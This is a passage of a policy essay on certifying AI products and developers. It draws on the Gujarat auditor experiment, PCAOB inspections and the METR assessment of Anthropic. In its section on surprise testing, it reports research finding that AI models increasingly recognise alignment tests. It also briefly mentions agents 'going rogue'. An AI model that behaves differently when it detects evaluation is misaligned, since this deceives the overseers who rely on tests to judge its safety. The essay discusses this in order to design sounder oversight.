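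The bill would stop states from requiring their own catastrophic-risk audits of AI developers, including Illinois's. The Illinois amendment already lets developers comply through a federal law with equivalent audits, so a company covered by both would see little change. But a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would face an audit under Illinois law and none under the federal bill. Connecticut's pilot might survive, because vendors take part voluntarily.

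In this table, the notified-body route covers high-risk products that need an outside examination under EU law:

| Law or bill | Who sets the bar | Who picks the assessor | Who sees the report | What a pass buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | The Act and European standards, which may leave the level of risk to the provider | Nobody; the provider assesses itself | The provider, and authorities on request | Permission to sell; a presumption of conformity if the provider follows harmonised standards |
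| EU AI Act, notified body | The Act and European standards | The provider | The provider and notified body, and authorities on request | Permission to sell |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, on subjects the state lists | The developer | The public and state officials, with redactions | Evidence of compliance, but no legal protection |
| Connecticut pilot | The verifier proposes and the state approves | The vendor, from up to five verifiers | The state receives data and an annual report from each verifier | Evidence in private suits over injury or property damage |
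| California SB 813 (failed) | A private body accredited by the attorney general | Typically the developer | – | A shield from tort claims |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | The developer, above a federal minimum | The developer | The public and officials, with redactions | Evidence that the developer followed its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Congress sets a benefit-risk test; the IVO proposes how to measure it and Commerce approves | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Commerce in full; the public with redactions | No shield, but probably a lower chance of an emergency order |

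## Who should choose and pay the certifier?

Most AI certification schemes and laws let the vendor choose its certifier. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the pollution regulator let economists change how some factories got their auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

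That system had safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 ($480), so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a new system:

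| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None until the end of the study | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on the back-checks |

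Near the end of the study, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Honest measurement is unlikely to have produced that pattern.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system were false passes, and the new system cut that share by about 80%. If auditors never failed a clean reading, then under the old system they passed about 65% of the readings that were actually over the limit, compared with about 14% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations at the plants they had been randomly assigned.

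About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the other group. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the board penalized plants. When it acted against plants slightly over the limit, it rarely threatened closure or cut off their power, but it usually did so when it acted against plants more than ten times over. Accurate audits therefore helped mainly where the regulator was willing to act on them.

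Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The sample was too small to test each part of the package separately, and the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor would get more work even if a pool paid the fee. If nobody checked the work, an assigned auditor could keep the fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would be tempted to invent the results.

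Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, although actual pollution there was probably falling. Audit firms also became more accurate at old-system plants after a back-check of one of their clients. Both patterns suggest that checking matters separately from the new system's other parts, but neither comes from a randomised comparison.

Gujarat adopted much of the package across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, so officials can't choose them either. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that academic auditors recheck the audits. Neither account mentions accuracy bonuses.

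India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later found problems with the reformed scheme. Its *Other important issues*, part of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes a check of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the plant's total emissions, and five of those got it wrong. Some readings didn't match the board's own inspections, and the board had not asked auditors about the missing figures. The state replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not totals. CAG did not repeat the auditors' measurements, so its review can't establish whether false passes had become common again. But random assignment is of limited use if the regulator doesn't read the reports carefully, and the state had cut the board's authorised staff from 728 to 505 in 2018.

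India's national rules on environmental audits, issued in August 2025, also require auditors to be assigned at random, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check compliance, and that the rules don't address conflicts of interest arising from who pays.

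### Leaving the choice to the vendor

The cheapest option is to let the vendor choose but ban the worst conflicts of interest, as Illinois does. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a conflict-of-interest standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, which better drafting could fix. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because an evaluator who wants a developer to invite it back has a reason to be lenient, whatever it has disclosed. Conflict rules are worth having under any arrangement, but Gujarat's old system had safeguards too and still produced mostly worthless audits.

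Rotation limits how long a certifier can keep a client. It reduces the certifier's hope of renewal and brings in someone who hasn't got used to the vendor's explanations. But every new certifier has to learn the product, which might take days for brain-scan software and months for the systems of a large AI developer. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

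The main objection to rotation is that the vendor usually picks the next certifier. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reports, probably because auditors who lost one plant still needed a reputation that would attract other plants. Rotation is more promising if someone other than the vendor picks the successor and the term is guaranteed. A certifier with a three-year appointment could then refuse a certificate in the first year without losing its fees for the other two.

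### Taking the choice away from the vendor

A public body could approve certifiers, group them by expertise and assign one to each vendor at a fixed fee. Vendors then couldn't shop for a lenient certifier, and certifiers wouldn't win more work by being lenient. The Franken amendment would have set up a similar system for credit ratings, but the direct evidence comes from Gujarat.

Assignment also has drawbacks. The public body has to run the system and match certifiers to products they understand. A certifier may be slow or careless if its work is guaranteed and the vendor can't dismiss it, so the public body needs back-checks and should give less work to certifiers that do badly. Software can make the draw fair, but certifiers will still lobby to get on the list it draws from. Where a certifier needs a long time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more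 than a year.

Vendors could pay a levy into a common pool that funds the examinations. If 2,000 AI products each needed a $40,000 examination every year, a levy of 0.4% on $20 billion in annual sales would cover the $80 million total. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund AI evaluators. The main objection to a levy is that certifiers would depend on whoever controls the pool, and a legislature under pressure from vendors could cut the budget.

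Paying certifiers from a pool probably matters less than taking away the vendor's choice of certifier. A vendor that pays a fixed fee to an assigned certifier has little financial influence over it, whereas a certifier paid from a pool still has to please the vendor if the vendor can choose another. A pool is more useful when nobody can predict how much work an examination will take. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, used $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI had paid for. If a certifier needs the developer's credits, the developer can influence how thorough the investigation is.

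Charitable donations can replace vendors' fees, but donors may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes close ties between many of the forum's members, the AI industry and the charities that fund AI safety work.

Buyers could also choose and pay. Auditors of factories that supply large brands reported more violations when the buyer paid, but credit ratings that investors paid for were not reliably better than those that issuers paid for. Buyers have trouble sharing the cost. A $200,000 test of brain-scan software would cost 500 hospitals only $400 each, but each hospital would be better off if the others paid. A purchasing group could solve this by charging all its members. The larger problem is that the buyer may not be the person at risk. An employer buying a hiring tool may care much more about speed than about the qualified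 applicants the tool rejects.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark would let vendors choose among competing private regulators, but have the government decide what those regulators must achieve. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator would get a licence by showing that its methods could meet that target, and every company in the field would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulator would write its own rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations. It might collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot risky driving.

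Companies could switch regulators, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. To keep them from competing by lowering safety, the government would measure the results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

Hadfield and Clark favor competition mainly because they argue it would attract investment in better ways of regulating AI. Governments struggle to hire top engineers, and engineers in public agencies have less to gain from inventing new tools. The government would also oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that won clients by cheating.

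The obvious objection to letting companies choose their regulator is that they will look for the most lenient one, as some car owners in New York seem to have done. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators may help their clients cheat, and they rely on the government to catch the regulators that do. Whether the government can catch them depends largely on how common the harm is.

Suppose the limit is two accidents per million miles, and each regulator's clients drive 50 million miles a year. The clients of a regulator that meets the limit would have about 100 accidents a year, while those of a regulator that allows three per million miles would have about 150. The government would notice within a year. Now suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and a lax one lets it rise to 1 in 100. The lax regulator would still have a 90% chance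 of going ten years without a catastrophe, and by then it might have most of the clients.

The precedents are mixed. Hadfield and Clark cite the failures of credit ratings and of the underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as warnings about weak government oversight. An earlier version of their proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, offers private certification of medical devices as a more hopeful example, but the PIP breast implant scandal makes that example less reassuring.

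Unlike their model, Connecticut's pilot lets the verifiers propose the safety targets. Stan reports that California's SB 813 passed, but AI Frontiers reports that it failed.

### Letting the insurer choose

An essay in AI Frontiers, also posted on the website of the think tank LawAI, calls developers' power to choose and pay their verifiers a "key design flaw" and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. The developer would still pay for verification through its premium. But the insurer would have to pay for harm caused by a developer it had wrongly judged safe, so it would have a reason to examine the developer carefully or hire a certifier that would.

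After Enron's collapse, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed a similar arrangement called *financial statement insurance*. A company would buy insurance to compensate its shareholders if its accounts proved false. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, and the company would publish its premium and the amount of cover. Investors could then see, for example, if insurers charged one company three times as much as another, which an auditor's pass would not show. The idea had little practical testing in the following decade. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where the audited party did not hire its auditor directly.

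Insurance also reduces the need to write detailed safety rules in advance. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves AI companies to find the most cost-effective precautions. An insurer's interests best match the public's when failures are fairly common, victims can prove their claims, and the policy covers the full loss. Brain-scan software might meet these conditions, since hospitals keep records and patients can sue over missed bleeds.

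Capping an insurance policy's payout weakens the insurer's incentive to demand safety. Suppose an AI developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and its policy pays at most $500 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $500,000. A $5 million safeguard that prevented the disaster would be an excellent investment for the public but a poor one for the insurer. Raising the cap helps only up to the amount the insurer can pay. Beyond that, the insurer would go bankrupt anyway, so it has little reason to care how much worse the damage gets.

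When disasters are rare, an insurer that underestimates the danger can also charge less than its rivals and make a profit for many years before one happens. A law requiring insurance would therefore need to set minimum levels of cover and capital, and to stop developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

Insurers also have less incentive to prevent harm that nobody can trace. If only one in ten people harmed by a hiring tool can prove it, the insurer will undervalue precautions by about 90%. An insurer can also save money by fighting claims instead of preventing harm. In a blog post on LawAI's website, an AIUC employee asks whether insurers will spread good practices or merely protect their clients "with legal maneuvering".

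Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed the means of checking clients that would have let them "discipline risk rather than merely price it". AI insurers have a similar problem, because they can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. Selling a policy doesn't by itself give insurers this access, but a law could require clients to provide it.

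For losses too large for insurers to cover, Trout (2024) proposes a government programme funded by a compulsory fee on each large training run, based on the amount of computing used. The fee would raise money from developers of the largest models, but a careful developer would pay the same as a reckless one for an equally large run.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. Developers that score worse on a standard, independent safety index would pay those investors a higher rate. The bonds could bring in more money than insurers have, but somebody would still have to choose and pay the people who compile the index.

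### A few developers and thousands of products

The most advanced AI models come from too few developers to support a competitive market in regulators, and the worst harms are too rare to reveal which regulator is lax. Mandatory insurance would help with these companies' smaller, more traceable losses, but it can't be the main safeguard against a catastrophe that no insurer could pay for.

A better arrangement would be for a public body to appoint each developer's certifier for a fixed term of several years, pay the certifier from a levy that also covers computing costs, and appoint a different one afterwards. Random selection matters less here, because there may be only two or three qualified candidates. Finding candidates without ties to the industry will be difficult. Bak-Coleman notes, for example, that the chief executive of Guidelight, an organisation that works on AI evaluation, used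 to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. The public body would need to limit how soon certifiers could take jobs with developers they had examined, and pay them enough to accept that restriction.

The market for ordinary AI products looks more like Gujarat's, where 42 audit firms served several hundred plants in the first year of the experiment. Software could randomly assign each vendor a certifier with the right expertise, and the vendor could pay a fee fixed for that type of product. Insurers could choose the certifier instead where claims are common and easy to trace, as with data leaks. Letting the vendor choose under conflict-of-interest rules is probably enough for office software that can do little harm.

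Private schemes could assign certifiers without waiting for a law. AIUC already approves the auditors for its standard, so it could also assign them. A large hospital group could require its suppliers to accept a certifier drawn at random from a list, and a vendor that wanted the contract would have little choice but to agree.

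## What keeps certifiers honest after they are approved?

Assigning certifiers at random removes much of their reason to please vendors, but an assigned certifier can still skip tests or overlook defects, and its staff may hope for jobs with the vendor. When an accreditation body approves a certifier, it has mostly examined staff and procedures, and can't yet know how often the certifier will be wrong. Finding out requires checks that continue after approval.

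### Re-testing certified products

A supervisor can discover a lax certifier by re-testing a small random sample of the products it approved. If 5% of the certifier's approvals are wrong, the chance that a sample of 60 contains only sound ones is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. Re-testing 60 products therefore gives the supervisor about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong approval.

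Finding no false passes in a sample of re-tests is weaker evidence than it seems. If a supervisor re-tests 60 products that a certifier passed and finds none unsafe, the certifier's false-pass rate is probably below 5%. But a certifier with a 1% rate would get the same result 55% of the time, and the supervisor would need 299 re-tests for a 95% chance of catching it. Errors in re-testing also raise the number needed. If re-testers recognise only 80% of unsafe products, the same chance of catching a certifier with a 5% rate takes 74 re-tests instead of 60. Small schemes need fewer re-tests. When a certifier has passed only 100 products and five are unsafe, 45 are enough if the re-tests are perfect.

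Comparing two certifiers takes more work. This table gives the number of re-tests that would have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant difference:

| Unsafe share of passes, first certifier | Unsafe share of passes, second certifier | Re-tests needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | about 85 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,200 |

The top row roughly corresponds to Certifiers A and B from the first section. A supervisor who runs 60 re-tests per certifier each year can catch a very bad certifier, but a ranking based on the results would mostly reflect luck.

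Decoys make it easier to compare certifiers when unsafe products are rare. The supervisor submits products it knows to be unsafe, as federal investigators did with Energy Star. Certifier A passes 20% of unsafe products and certifier B passes 90%, so out of ten decoys A would pass about two and B about nine. Convincing decoys are hard to make. For brain-scan software, the supervisor would probably have to persuade a vendor to lend it a working product, then deliberately damage it. The supervisor should also submit some sound products, because otherwise a certifier that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

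Back-checks deter false passes only if the certifier is penalized when one is found. In the earlier example, a certifier gained $200,000 by keeping a client it should have refused. If re-testers examine 10% of passes and catch 80% of the false ones they examine, each false pass has an 8% chance of discovery, and the penalty must exceed $2.5 million to make false passes unprofitable. If they examine 30%, a penalty of about $830,000 is enough. A small certifier couldn't pay $2.5 million, so frequent re-tests with moderate penalties are likely to work better than rare re-tests with very large ones.

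A certifier can defeat back-checks by learning in advance which products the re-testers will pick, or by choosing the re-testers. It can also lobby to end the checks. Medicare gave up its look-back surveys of hospitals after most commenters urged it to. A law that set a minimum number of back-checks each year would at least make a similar decision more visible.

### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They don't redo the audit, so they can find careless work more easily than wrong opinions.

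Some foreign governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors on their territory, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

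This is some of the best evidence that supervision changes auditors' behaviour, though countries that bar foreign inspectors may differ in other ways. The finding on manipulated earnings is more reassuring than the increase in warnings, because it concerns the accounts themselves. More warnings could have meant only that auditors had become cautious, as rating agencies did after the Dodd-Frank Act.

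Inspection works badly when auditors know which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG partners obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and from a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

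The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and plans to overhaul its inspections, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. It will aim enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. It has also created five specialist enforcement units, as Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. Focusing on damage is a reasonable way to spend limited money, but a supervisor that waits for damage will miss many false passes that have so far been harmless only by luck.

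Other changes would reduce outside scrutiny. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the PCAOB was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

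That same month, the board's inspection reports on the six largest firms showed better results, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The firms may have done better audits, but the results would also improve if the board picked easier files or judged them more leniently. Re-inspecting a random sample of files each year by the same method would help rule that out.

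The PCAOB is nevertheless the model for the most detailed proposal on auditing AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The proposal calls for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. It also recommends that AI companies, charities, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality. Some contributors work for organisations that could win auditing business, including METR, the testing company UL Solutions and AIUC, so their support for a body that could put them out of business deserves more weight than their support for more audits.

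Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. The KPMG case suggests adding one for moves between supervisors and auditors. Bans on selling advice to certified clients also need to cover sister companies and commissions for recommending consultants, because a certifier could otherwise use either to get around the ban. To find these arrangements, an inspector would have to check the certifier's accounts, which a review of audit files would not cover.

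### Lessons from eight federal programmes

American agencies have long relied on private verifiers. McAllister compared eight such programmes at six agencies, drawing on official documents and twenty interviews. Four cover mandatory standards for imported food, children's products, medical devices and telecommunications equipment, and the other four cover voluntary standards for workplace product safety, organic food, energy efficiency and water efficiency.

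McAllister judges success by six measures: the verifiers' reliability, companies' compliance, the programme's addition to the agency's capacity, public acceptance, industry acceptance, and whether companies use the verifiers when they have a choice. Only the first two measure whether a programme does its job. A lenient verifier could improve the last two, since companies will readily use one that passes them.

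McAllister advises agencies to match a programme's strictness to the risk from non-compliance, use existing assessment standards where possible, secure access to information for themselves and the public, and commit to oversight. Oversight is the easiest of these to neglect, because agencies often turn to private verifiers when they are short of staff. An agency that can't afford inspectors may not be able to afford people to check the verifiers either, so it should probably secure the money for those checks before it approves any verifiers.

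### What a public register should contain

Anyone can look up an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but they can't see the evidence behind it or which vendors failed. A better register would list each certificate's exact scope and product version, the test results, the certifier's reasons, and any refusals, suspensions and withdrawals.

Refusals are the most important decisions for a register to record. Suppose again that 20 of 100 products are unsafe, and that every certifier passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Only 5.3% of the products that pass at the first attempt are unsafe. But if two certifiers refuse a product and a third then passes it unchanged, the chance that it is unsafe is 78%. Readers of a register that lists only passes can't tell the two groups apart.

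Vendors can fairly object that a company that fails, fixes its product and passes has used certification as intended, and that publishing its failure could discourage others from applying. The register could deal with this by showing what the company changed between attempts. Even if the register doesn't publish failures, certifiers should see one another's refusals, so that a vendor can't hide two refusals from a third certifier.

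A register also needn't include everything. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit observes that sustainability schemes focus on disclosing their goals, definitions, methods and results, and that patients can sometimes look up health care outcomes and judge for themselves. Buyers of AI products would often learn more from a few outcome figures for each version than from a 200-page audit report.

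### When the best evidence is secret

Publication is harder when the evidence would help a competitor or an attacker. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR issued no certificate, but it faced the same problem as a certifier whose conclusion depends on a client's secrets.

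METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

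Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk being assessed. But the information is also commercially valuable, so withholding it benefits Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how much safety and commercial interest each influenced the redactions.

The case also shows why outside access is useful even when the public sees little. Without an outside reader, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring version. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR read both versions, and its *Review of the "Risks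 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same subject line, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that the need to keep information from competitors doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that promises confidentiality. This is persuasive, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and members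 of Parliament would need expert help to interpret the data.

Brundage and colleagues similarly propose giving the public a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see everything. When the evidence can't be published, it would also help to have a second assessor review the same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusion. If both reached the same conclusion, outsiders would have more reason to believe it.

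It would work less well where experts disagree about what the evidence means. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Two assessors who share a mistaken assumption could agree for years. This is a smaller worry for brain-scan software, because the secret part is a set of scans and anyone can understand the count of missed bleeds.

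Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. Four developers took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk of AI agents used inside the companies going rogue. METR said that no redactions were important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than what that assessment covered.

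### Access and surprise

METR had access to Anthropic only because the company allowed it. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Some evidence suggests that criticism doesn't lead to lost access. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and by October it had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". But this is one company's choice, which it could reverse next year. A certifier needs access rights that the vendor can't withdraw after seeing early findings.

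A certifier also needs control of the final text. When METR (2026) drafted a summary for a September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the result. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. One way to enforce this is to send the draft to the supervisor and the vendor on the same day, so the supervisor can see every later change.

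Surprise checks help catch vendors that behave differently when they are being examined. PIP, for example, always knew when TÜV Rheinland was coming. An unannounced visit to a software company would reveal much less, but a certifier can make surprise requests. It could ask for the complete logs from a random day in the past year, due within a few hours. That is enough time to send genuine logs, but little time to invent logs that are consistent with customers' records.

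Testers can also use the product through an ordinary customer account without telling the vendor. Contracts that forbid such tests would have to make an exception for certifiers. Even if the vendor doesn't know about a test, the AI may recognise it. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Past customer requests, with the personal details changed, should be harder to recognise as tests.

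### When the model changes

A certificate that was accurate on the day of the examination can be wrong a week later. Suppose a vendor updates its product weekly, and each update has a 1% chance of making it unsafe. After a year, there is a 41% chance that at least one update has made the product unsafe. If someone re-tests it every quarter and the vendor fixes any problems found, the chance that it is unsafe never rises above about 12%.

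Most rules require a new examination only after a "material" change, and the vendor usually decides what is material. A vendor that wants to avoid an examination can call every change minor. A vendor may also not know about a change, because its supplier can alter the underlying model without the vendor releasing anything.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They would have auditors occasionally review slow-moving matters in depth, such as how a company makes safety decisions. They would add reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and constant automated monitoring of the rest. For an ordinary product, the certifier could run the same automated tests on every release and re-examine the product if the results moved by more than a set amount.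 Part of the test set would have to stay secret and change over time, or the vendor could tune each release to pass while the product got worse in other ways.

### Tips, lawsuits and suspensions

Many people at a dishonest company may know about a fraud that an auditor misses, as some of PIP's staff did. Their tips should go to the supervisor rather than the certifier, since a certifier that depends on the vendor has a reason to ignore them, and some may concern the certifier itself. Employees who report fraud need protection from dismissal and from confidentiality agreements. Rivals and angry former employees will send false tips, so a tip should lead to a surprise check before any suspension.

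Liability lets victims act when the supervisor doesn't, but it can push certifiers to refuse sound products. It is therefore better to penalize careless work than every bad outcome. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. Somebody must then keep those practices demanding, because a certifier protected for following a checklist has little reason to investigate something odd that isn't on it.

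Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act tie a verifier's approval or licence to harm from the models it verified. A scheme can also suspend the product's own certificate, and it should do so quickly when a serious incident suggests a repeatable defect. Unlike a lawsuit, a suspension has to happen before anyone is certain what went wrong. Suspension gives vendors a reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for hiding one should be much worse than the suspension.

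### A scheme for an AI hiring tool

A tool that screens job applications is a hard case, because rejected applicants rarely learn why. Suppose that a group of large employers agrees to buy only certified tools, and that 200 tools are on the market. The scheme might run like this:

| Step | Failure it addresses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard with published thresholds | Vendors pass on paperwork | All vendors, through a levy |
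| Scope statement naming version, jobs and settings | A certificate for one use gets applied to another | The vendor |
| Randomly assigned certifier, fixed fee | Vendors shop for a lenient certifier | The vendor |
| Secret test set and undisclosed applications | Vendors tune the tool to the test | The vendor, and employers that host the tests |
| Register of passes, refusals and results | Vendors hide failures | The levy, and vendors that lose some secrecy |
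| Automated tests of every release | The certificate goes out of date | The vendor |
| 60 back-checks a year | Certifiers are careless or lenient | The levy, plus a penalty on certifiers for false passes |
| Monthly figures and a complaints line | Nobody notices harm in use | Employers and the levy |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Unsafe tools stay in use | The vendor and its customers |

A committee that includes applicants' representatives first writes the standard. A panel of recruiters, who can't see names or the tool's scores, then identifies the qualified applicants in a large set of real applications. The set includes at least 500 applications from each group that the standard compares. The tool must advance at least 85% of the qualified applicants and no more than 30% of the unqualified. The share of qualified applicants it advances in each group must be at least 0.9 times the share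 in the group with the highest rate. Because the recruiters may be biased, the committee publishes how often they disagreed with each other.

The vendor then states what it wants certified, for example version 4.2 for warehouse and call-centre jobs, with the cut-off score that employers use. The certification doesn't cover an employer that raises the cut-off. The certifier runs the secret test set and checks the vendor's logs. With a few employers' permission, it also submits pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's name, through their ordinary websites.

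If the tool advances 91% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, the ratio is 0.88 and the certifier refuses to certify the tool. The refusal goes into the register. The vendor can fix the tool and return to the same certifier, and the register then shows both results.

Once the tool is on sale, the certifier tests each release automatically. Employers also report each month how many applicants from each group the tool advanced. These figures can't prove bias, because the applicants for a particular job may differ between groups, but a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' advancement rates for two months in a row triggers a new test within ten days. If the tool fails that test, or the vendor refuses access, the scheme suspends the certificate and alerts every employer that uses the tool.

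Meanwhile, the supervisor re-tests 60 of the 200 tools. If ten of the 200 are false passes and the re-testers reliably recognise them, the supervisor has a 97% chance of finding at least one. When it finds one, it re-tests more of the tools passed by the same certifier to see whether the mistake was isolated.

If an examination costs $40,000, a back-check costs $30,000, and everything else the levy covers costs $1.2 million a year, vendors pay an average of $55,000 each per year. That is 11 cents per application for a tool that screens 500,000 applications a year, but $11 for one that screens 5,000, so the levy should depend on the number of applications screened.

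A vendor that can't fix a suspended tool within 60 days loses the certificate. The register keeps the entry, with the reason and the versions affected, and employers in the group must stop using the tool. The vendor must also pay those employers to have people reconsider the applicants the tool has rejected since it last passed a test. Vendors will dislike this payment rule more than any other, but without it the harm from the tool's failure would fall on those applicants.
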